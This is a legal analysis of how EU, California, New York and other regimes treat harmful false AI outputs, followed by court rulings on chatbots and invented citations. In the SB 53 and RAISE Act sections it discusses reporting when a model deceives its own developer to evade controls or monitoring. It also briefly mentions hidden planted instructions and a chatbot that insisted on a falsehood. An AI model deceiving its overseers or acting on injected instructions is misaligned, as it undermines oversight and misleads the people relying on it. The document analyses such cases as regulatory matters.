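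The duty to report is harder to apply to infringements of fundamental rights. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) would limit reports under Article 73 to large-scale infringements, but it expressly excludes the duty in Article 55, and the Code has no such limit. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a conviction for fraud. Like the hiring system's invented conviction, this could breach data-protection law, so on a literal reading the model's developer might have to report this one answer within 15 days. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could then have to send the AI Office a huge number of reports, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

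A false legal answer is less likely to count as a reportable incident. If a tenant loses a €3,000 claim because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline, her health is unharmed, and it is doubtful that lost money alone is serious harm to property. The same doubt arises under Article 73.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 was enacted on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Because the threshold is based on computation, a developer that trains an equally capable model with less of it can fall outside the law. Starting by January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

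The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
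- a model's deception of its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

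The developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California requires far less information than the Code. The state's reporting form must cover the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. These items do not require the developer to explain the cause or supply the output.

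### How New York came to use the same definition

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test. It tied safety incidents to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or $1 billion in damage, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. The earlier text on Counsel Stack would have given developers 72 hours to notify the attorney general and the state's homeland security division.

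As the law firm Davis Polk explains, Governor Kathy Hochul approved that bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments. That month, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still gave New York's limit as 100 deaths and California's as 50. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

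The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original article with one that copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It also specifies that a fall in share value is not property damage, so a false answer that cut a company's market value by $2 billion would not count on that ground alone.

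New York kept its shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger prevents a developer from delaying the deadline by prolonging its own investigation. New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger.

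### What the state laws do with falsehoods

A false medical or legal answer that harms one patient or loses one legal claim falls far below the catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Even if a chatbot gave the same wrong dose to thousands of people and 60 of them died, this would probably not qualify. Each conversation might count as a separate incident, and, more importantly, an honest mistake about a dose is neither help with a weapon nor an escape from human control, and would not normally be a crime if a person made it.

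Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose model. A chatbot answer that repeated a dangerous dose from a web page could fall under that exclusion, even if many more people saw it than had ever read the page.

Both laws list "theft by false pretense" among the relevant crimes, which is the closest the definition comes to covering a falsehood told to the public. An AI agent that tricked people out of money without meaningful human supervision could meet that part of the test. But the scheme would also have to take more than $1 billion in a single incident, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

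The laws treat deception of the developer very differently. If a model misleads its own developer to escape oversight, the developer may have to report it even though nobody has been hurt. Legislatures included this duty because a developer deceived by its own model may lose the means of noticing later, more dangerous behaviour, whereas a patient told the wrong dose can ask a pharmacist. The clause is narrow, because an ordinary false statement to an engineer would not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer itself also judges whether the risk is materially higher, usually from evidence nobody else has.

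Gomez and colleagues consider this clause the only current trigger that does not require confirmed harm. The five-day deadline in the EU's Code may be another, since it covers theft of a model's weights and does not mention injury. However, the Code gives priority to the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires one of the four harms and does not list a cybersecurity breach. A developer could therefore argue that a theft is reportable only once someone has used the stolen model to cause harm.

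| Event | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A false dose leads to one death | Probably reportable within 10 days | Not reportable |
| A false legal answer costs a user €3,000 | Doubtful | Not reportable |
| A nurse notices a false dose in time | Not reportable alone | Not reportable |
| Someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Five-day deadline, but the Act's definition requires harm | Not reportable |
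| A model deceives its developer to escape oversight and nobody is hurt | Not reportable on that ground alone | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

The state laws prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements to the public about the catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. This rule covers the company's own statements rather than its models' outputs. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

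### Harm inside another company's product

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds an advice app on a developer's model, and the app's false answer puts a customer in hospital. The customer doesn't know which model the app uses, and the developer may have a record of the answer but no sign that anyone fell ill. The pharmacy is best placed to connect the illness to the answer. But the app is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not require the pharmacy to report anything.

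Under Commitment 9, signatories review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. They also tell users and the firms that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents. The Code suggests other methods, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. If a developer puts its own model into a product, it must monitor the model there as well.

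None of this obliges the pharmacy to tell the developer, because only model developers sign the Code. Its recitals mention that cooperation may involve agreements to share information, and a contract is probably the best solution. A developer could require every business customer to pass on complaints of serious harm within a day or two. Without such a term, the developer depends on someone choosing to report the harm or on press coverage, which is unlikely for a single hospital stay.

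The two US state laws have less detail on how developers should identify incidents. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents, but neither state prescribes methods. When releasing a new model, every frontier developer must give people a way to contact it. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents directly to the state. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

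Neither reporting section requires a firm that builds on a model to notify the developer of an incident. This gap matters less than in the EU, because the worst events on the states' lists would be hard to miss and the developer is the most likely to discover that a model has deceived it. But a loss of control that injures even one person is also reportable, and it could easily happen in a customer's system. Sidhu and colleagues note that when effects are diffuse, developers and deployers may be unable to detect an incident unless the people affected report it.

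Even if a large developer learns of the harm, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) preserves its right to argue that another person, company or factor was responsible.

### The position in December 2026

Article 55 already applies, unlike the high-risk rules that the EU postponed. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those powers include demanding information, obtaining access to a model and ordering a recall.

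New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Failing to report an incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

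Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well these reporting duties work, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California must produce anonymised summaries from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York's launch announcement reported no incidents, though the duty had not yet begun. If California's first summary contains no incidents, that could mean that none occurred, that developers missed them or that the definition excluded them.

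*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets New York's new office add reporting requirements by rule, including requirements for information from after an incident. Such a rule could require developers to explain what a model's output contributed to the harm, but it could not change the statute's definition of an incident.

Illinois also has a law similar to those in the EU, China, California and New York. It is the third US state to enact a law on frontier models that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) says the Illinois law starts in 2027.

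The federal government may still override the state rules. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul approved the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and New York was still preparing to enforce its law eleven months later.

Both states can also designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as their own, and developers can then follow those instead. New York would still require copies of any reports that developers send to federal authorities. California's law has no such requirement, so its emergency office might receive no reports from developers that follow the federal rules.

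## How other fields of law decide what is serious enough

Well before anyone wrote reporting rules for AI, regulators of medicine, finance and personal data had to decide which failures were serious enough to report. Some of their tests already cover false AI answers, and others serve as models for AI rules. For example, the European Commission adapted its list of serious harms to health under the AI Act from guidance on medical devices.

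### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, sometimes requires a report even when nobody has suffered any harm. Under the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer must report information that reasonably suggests either of the following:

- one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury
- one of its devices malfunctioned, and the same fault would probably play a part in a death or serious injury if it happened again

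Under the FDA's rules, a device "contributed" to an injury if it may have been a factor, and they expressly include events that result from user error. The draft guidance on the AI Act excludes unexpected user errors. If software wrongly clears a scan, an understaffed hospital skips the second check, and the patient dies, an American manufacturer has to report the death and can dispute fault later.

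The rule on malfunctions covers many near misses. In the earlier example of a patient summary that left out an allergy, a nurse noticed in time and the AI Act required no report. If the software were a medical device in the US, its manufacturer would have to report the omission within 30 days, because the same error could easily kill the next patient. But the manufacturer would first have to learn of the error. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, and doctors' offices have no reporting duty.

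The FDA defines a serious injury more narrowly than the EU does, as one that is life-threatening, causes permanent damage or impairment, or needs treatment to prevent such damage or impairment. A wrong dose that puts someone in hospital overnight with no lasting effects might not qualify, but the European Commission's draft counts any condition that requires a hospital stay.

Manufacturers normally have 30 calendar days to report. They have only five working days if the event requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, which an analysis of trends can reveal. This shorter limit could matter a great deal for language models, because one fault can affect every hospital that uses the same version. Hospitals have ten working days. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. If they know who the manufacturer is, they report serious injuries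 only to the manufacturer.

The 30-day period starts when any of the manufacturer's employees becomes aware of a reportable event, so a support worker could start it by reading a complaint about a dangerous answer. For importers, eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* specifies that the information can come from any source, including unpublished scientific literature.

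A company does not have to report if a doctor, nurse or other qualified person reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to the injury. It must keep the information behind that conclusion, and FDA staff can inspect it. The AI Act would benefit from a similar rule, because the authorities otherwise have almost no way to see a provider's decision not to report. The FDA's regulation also lets companies deny that a report is an admission. This protects them more firmly than the similar assurance in the EU's Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

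### When a chatbot is a medical device

This applies only if the chatbot is a medical device. In the US, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker's claims are the main evidence of intent, though the FDA can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

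In EU law, whether a product is a medical device also depends partly on the purpose its manufacturer intends, as shown in the label, instructions and advertising. In a 2017 case brought by Snitem, a French trade association, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. A hospital's AI dose checker would therefore count as a medical device.

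A general search summary would not normally qualify in either jurisdiction, even if it gave the same wrong dose and a reader died. The device rules have much the same gap as the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A company that advertises its chatbot as a way to check symptoms takes on reporting duties that a competitor can avoid by calling its product a general assistant, regardless of what people ask it.

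### When minor errors become more common

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices defines an incident broadly. The definition, as quoted by the European Commission, covers any malfunction and "any inadequacy in the information supplied by the manufacturer". An incident is serious if it led, might have led or might lead to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Near misses can therefore be reportable, as in the US. As adopted, the regulation gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 days if there was a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days if there is a serious public health threat.

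Article 88 of the regulation adds a duty that the AI Act lacks. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks, and the incidents have led or could lead to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

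A manufacturer of software that summarises medication records might expect every 10,000 summaries to contain 20 minor dosage errors, all of which pharmacists normally catch. If the errors are independent, chance would usually produce between 11 and 29. If the next 10,000 summaries contained 45 errors after an update to the language model, the increase would be far too large to be chance. The manufacturer would have to report the increase if it made the risk to patients unacceptable, even though nobody had been ill and no single error was serious. It would not have to report a similar rise in spelling mistakes.

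Article 88 does not set a deadline in days. The manufacturer chooses the statistical method and documents the expected error rate, so a manufacturer that expected 50 errors would not treat 45 as unusual. A high error rate that stays the same from the first day also never counts as an increase. Trend reporting therefore works best for faults introduced by an update.

Gomez and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI in general, in which firms would report abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Some harms, such as chatbots' effects on users' mental health, are spread over so many people that they never form a single event, and a rule triggered by any harm would always be triggered. AI products that are medical devices in the EU already fall under a version of this approach. Gomez and colleagues write that no AI framework has yet adopted it, which may be true of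 laws written for AI.

The proposal also depends on firms counting the same things. OpenAI measures signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking among its users, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential". Gomez and colleagues point out that these categories overlap but are not identical, so nobody can add the two companies' figures. False outputs would raise the same problem, since one firm might count every wrong answer and another only those that users complained about.

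### Technology failures in finance

DORA, the EU law for financial firms, has the most detailed numbers of any test here. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets them out:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value |
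| Reputation | Any one of several signs, such as media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a service that supports critical functions |
| Geography | An effect in two or more member states |
| Data | An effect on data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 in costs and losses for the firm |

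The first criterion also covers effects on other financial firms and on especially important clients. The incident must affect critical services, such as those that require a financial licence, and must normally meet at least two thresholds. A successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses does not need a second threshold. Gomez and colleagues recommend DORA as a model but list its numerical thresholds without these conditions, which makes the test look easier to meet than it is.

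A false answer can meet the thresholds quite easily. Suppose a bank's chatbot spends three days telling 10,000 of a service's 90,000 clients that they cannot claim a €30 refund. The incident meets two thresholds, because it affected 11% of the clients and lasted longer than 24 hours. The customers' €300,000 in lost refunds does not count towards the cost criterion, which covers only the firm's own costs and losses, including any compensation it pays. Oddly, this makes a bank that compensates its customers more likely to have a reportable incident than one that refuses.

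The main obstacle is that a false answer may not be an "ICT-related incident". DORA defines one as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and adversely affects data or the firm's services. In the refund example, the chatbot gave a false answer, but nobody broke into any system, the chatbot stayed online and the bank's records remained correct. The bank could therefore reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

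The answer would probably be different if an attacker had altered the refund rules in the bank's database and the chatbot had repeated them. The European Commission counts unauthorised changes that make data inaccurate as possible data losses. A false answer about payments might also qualify without an attack, because DORA has a separate category for incidents that harm payment services, whether or not technology caused them. A likely example is a chatbot giving thousands of customers the wrong account number for their loan repayments.

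To account for small losses that add up, DORA requires a firm to treat incidents as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, occur at least twice within six months and together meet the test for a major incident. The firm must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest firms are exempt. A fault that misled 6% of a service's clients in March and a different 6% in June could therefore meet the client threshold.

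A companion regulation, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301, sets the deadlines. The firm must normally send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. These deadlines suit an outage or a cyberattack that the firm can see at once. A false answer is harder to detect, so the 24 hours may not begin until a customer complains.

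### False statements about a person

EU data-protection law forbids many false statements without requiring anyone to report them. noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation, relied on this prohibition in a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving a 21-year sentence.

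Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does have three sons, and ChatGPT got his home town right. These details could make the story more convincing to someone who knew him slightly. He complained to OpenAI, which sent him a standard reply.

The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which also applies in Norway. That article requires personal data to be accurate and obliges the organisation responsible to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. It sets no minimum level of harm, so Holmen did not have to show that anyone else had seen the answer or that he had lost money, though noyb argues that the story could damage his private life if it spread in his community.

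OpenAI warns users that its output may be inaccurate, and noyb goes a little too far in treating this as an admission that ChatGPT cannot comply with the accuracy principle. A warning does not make a false statement true, but the law requires reasonable steps to correct errors, and what is reasonable for a language model is unsettled. OpenAI could point out that it later gave ChatGPT web search, which noyb accepts may make the false story less likely to reappear. Correction is also difficult because the model has no record of claims about Holmen that an engineer can look up and edit. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to impose a fine.

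No authority has decided the case. noyb filed it in Norway on 20 March 2025 and argued that OpenAI's Irish office was mainly a sales operation with no real control over the model, but the Irish regulator became the lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, and the last entry in its log was from June 2025.

OpenAI probably had no duty to notify a regulator about the false murder story. The GDPR's notification rule covers a "personal data breach", meaning a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. ChatGPT invented the story without any breach of security. If a fault had instead shown Holmen's real conversations to a stranger, OpenAI would probably have had to notify the regulator within 72 hours, and this could be true even if the conversations revealed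 only a mildly embarrassing fact.

An AI agent that damages stored records comes closer to causing a data breach than one that only displays a false sentence, which leaves the stored data unchanged. If an agent wrongly overwrote 2,000 patients' medical histories, that would be an accidental alteration of personal data, and regulators could well treat the hospital's failure to prevent it as a breach of security.

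In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the notification rule in the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the AI amendment that took effect in July 2026. CMS's *The EU's digital omnibus* explains that the proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for breaches likely to create a high risk. Companies would report cyber incidents under several laws through one EU portal, on the principle of "report once, share many", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. CMS lists five laws that the portal would cover, and the AI Act is not among them.

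None of these changes had become law by early November 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want a national portal in each country instead of a single EU one. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that the member states also support a 96-hour deadline, but the current limit is still 72 hours. The outcome will make little difference to false outputs, because the longer deadline and higher threshold would still apply only to breaches of security.

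### What matters to investors

The Supreme Court set US securities law's reasonable-investor test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which a shareholder complained that a document used to seek votes on a deal had left out important facts. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court rejected a looser test that covered any fact a shareholder *might* consider important, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information. Authorities that receive incident reports also risk being buried in trivial ones.

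In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks that were under way. The talks might have failed, so the Court had to decide when an uncertain event is material. It held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company.

For example, a company worth $10 billion might have two faulty chatbots. One has given patients wrong doses, which has a 5% chance of costing the company $2 billion. The other has misinformed customers about refunds, which has a 90% chance of costing it $5 million. Multiplying probability by cost gives $100 million for the dosing errors, or 1% of the company's value, and $4.5 million for the refund errors, or less than 0.05%. The dosing errors are much more likely to be material, even though the company will probably never pay for them. The Court set no formula or cut-off, so the multiplication only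 illustrates the reasoning.

This test is a poor guide to public harm. For a company worth $1 trillion, the same expected loss of $100 million is only 0.01% of its value, so the largest AI developers could do a great deal of damage before their investors needed to know. Materiality also does not create a duty to disclose, and the Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading without such a duty.

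One such duty comes from a 2023 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The rule covers only "unauthorized" occurrences that jeopardise the company's systems or the information in them. Wrong answers from a chatbot that is working normally would not qualify, however much they cost the company. If an outsider caused the wrong answers by planting hidden instructions, the company would find it much harder to argue that it had nothing to disclose.

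### What matters to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, applies the broadest test. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or their conduct regarding it. The FTC presumes that claims about cost, health or safety are material. It does not need to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that a consumer lost money.

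The toilet-paper agent's wrong answer could meet this test if it happened in the US. It misstated what the customer would get for the price, and a reasonable customer might have cancelled the subscription because of it. A chat widget that mentioned a small joining fee but not the monthly subscription would be a clearer case. The FTC chooses which cases to prioritize, so it would be unlikely to pursue a single mistake that a company corrected quickly, even if the mistake met the test.

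The test has no numerical threshold and no reporting deadline, because companies do not have to report deceptive statements to the FTC. The agency usually learns of them from complaints, the press or its own investigations.

| Test | What triggers it | Deadline | An ordinary false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Possible contribution to death or serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | 30 days; 5 working days for urgent risks | Reportable if the software is a device and the error is dangerous |
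| EU medical devices | Actual or possible serious harm, or a significant rise in minor incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days; none in days for trends | Same, and a rise in minor errors can count |
| DORA | A security failure that affects critical services and usually meets two thresholds | 4 hours after classification, at most 24 after awareness | Probably not reportable, except perhaps for payments |
| GDPR accuracy | Inaccurate personal data | No report | Can be unlawful if it concerns a person |
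| GDPR breach | A breach of security that puts people at risk | 72 hours | Not normally reportable |
| SEC cyber rule | A material, unauthorised incident | 4 business days after finding it material | Not reportable |
| FTC deception | A misleading claim likely to affect consumers' choices | No report | Can be unlawful if it concerns a product |

Most false answers from general chatbots about law, taxes, voting or history meet none of these tests. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline and she loses a €3,000 claim, the chatbot is not a medical device, its security has not failed, the answer was not about a person or something she was thinking of buying, and the sum is too small to matter to investors. The painkiller death nearly falls outside these tests as well. The FTC might have a case because a wrong dose affects how a consumer uses a product, but the search engine was not selling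 the painkiller and would not have to report the death under any of these rules.

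## Court rulings on businesses and professionals that relied on AI answers

Courts and tribunals have ruled on several false AI answers whose harm was far too small to trigger any reporting law, including one about an airline's refund policy and another about two doctors' qualifications. Most of these disputes were about who was responsible for the mistake, and the size of the harm hardly mattered.

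### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), quotes a screenshot in which the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the words "bereavement fares" in the same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip.

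Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

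Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, though it is often attributed to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

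To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. He accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. He also found the reliance reasonable because a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.

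Rivers explained his finding of negligence less fully. He held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he criticised it for expecting customers to check one page against another. This explains why Moffatt could trust the answer, but not what the airline should have done differently. Rivers had little evidence to work with because Air Canada gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

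Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. He made two mistakes in adding up the fares, each of which cost Moffatt C$10, so on his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

The ruling is a weak precedent. The tribunal handles civil claims of up to C$5,000, Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence. In an unrelated case, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its earlier decisions as "not binding", though persuasive. According to the Provincial Court of British Columbia's *Claims up to $5,000*, a party can ask a judge to take a claim away from the tribunal if the issue is important enough to need a precedent. National's *What does the Air Canada's chatbot case tell us about AI liability?* concludes that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't be written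 in small claims court.

The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that an ordinary negligence claim can succeed without any law on AI. Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The ruling leaves open whether the airline's contract could have protected it. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never gave tribunal member Rivers a copy, so he held that it had not proved that defence.

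### Later rulings on chatbots

A German court reached a similar result in 2026 with much fuller reasoning. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers beauty treatments and has two managing directors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 its website chatbot answered three questions about their qualifications. It called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments, and each time it offered to book an appointment. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training, and there is no specialist title in aesthetic medicine or aesthetic treatments.

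Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sent the company a warning and later sued. The company switched the chatbot off at once, then had it reprogrammed to answer neutrally and to filter out the German word for a specialist doctor. It admitted the error but refused to sign an undertaking not to repeat it. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company not to make the claims again, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay the association's €260 warning fee.

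The Hamm court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The company had argued that the system worked autonomously, so no human had decided to make the false statements. The judges replied that the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit what it output, as the quick repair showed. They relied on a 2021 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that generated contracts. The comparison is imperfect because that software assembled text people had written, whereas a language model generates new sentences. The judges acknowledged this difference but thought it irrelevant, since both programs handle each request without human involvement.

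Under German unfair competition law, a misleading statement is unlawful if it could lead a consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, a materiality test much like the FTC's. A doctor's qualifications clearly matter to someone choosing a cosmetic procedure, so the association could win without proving a loss or finding a patient who had booked because of the chatbot.

The judgment is against the two doctors' company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the court as holding the doctors responsible. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. As of June 2026 the judgment was not final, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

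The Hangzhou Internet Court in China refused to hold an operator liable for its AI system's false answer. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that a man surnamed Liang asked the system about a university in June 2025. The system described a nonexistent campus and repeated that it existed. When Liang produced evidence against this, the system offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its answer was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. Liang sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan.

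The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. It held that an AI system has no legal status of its own. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that the promise of compensation did not bind the company. Liang therefore had to show that the company was at fault. Song and Wang report that the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and warning users that answers might be wrong.

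The two outcomes can be reconciled by looking at what each company could have checked. Aesthetify's chatbot answered questions about the company's own staff, and Aesthetify could have checked those answers in an afternoon. The Chinese company had developed a general assistant, and no developer can check everything such a system might say about every university. Air Canada misstated its own refund policy, which puts it much closer to Aesthetify's position, so the Hangzhou ruling would probably not have helped it. However, not all courts excuse companies for what their general systems say. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court held a search company liable for its AI summaries.

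DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling on a business's chatbot as of June 2026. But a California law enacted in 2025, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the fault.

### Invented citations

Lawyers have even less room to blame an AI system, because they owe the court a duty of honesty and vouch for what they file. The landmark case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a man sued an airline over a personal injury. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that his lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

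In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. His reasons included the initial error and his finding that they had acted in bad faith by standing behind the invented opinions after others had challenged them.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of such cases from around the world. It includes an earlier one from April 2023, in which Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a submission co-written with ChatGPT. The total has grown quickly:

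| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The July figure comes from NPR (2025) and the October figure from Vaquill AI, a company that blogs about legal technology. Between May and October, the database grew by about five cases a day. About two-thirds of the cases in the October total were from the US.

These figures count court decisions, and Charlotin normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He leaves out mere allegations and any false citation that nobody noticed. He told NPR that he suspected there were many more. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking citations more often. The database covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, so it does not measure how often lawyers make this mistake.

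In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal against a murder conviction. The false material included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A judge can look up a precedent to see whether it exists, but invented testimony misstates what happened, and in a murder case it could affect whether someone stays in prison.

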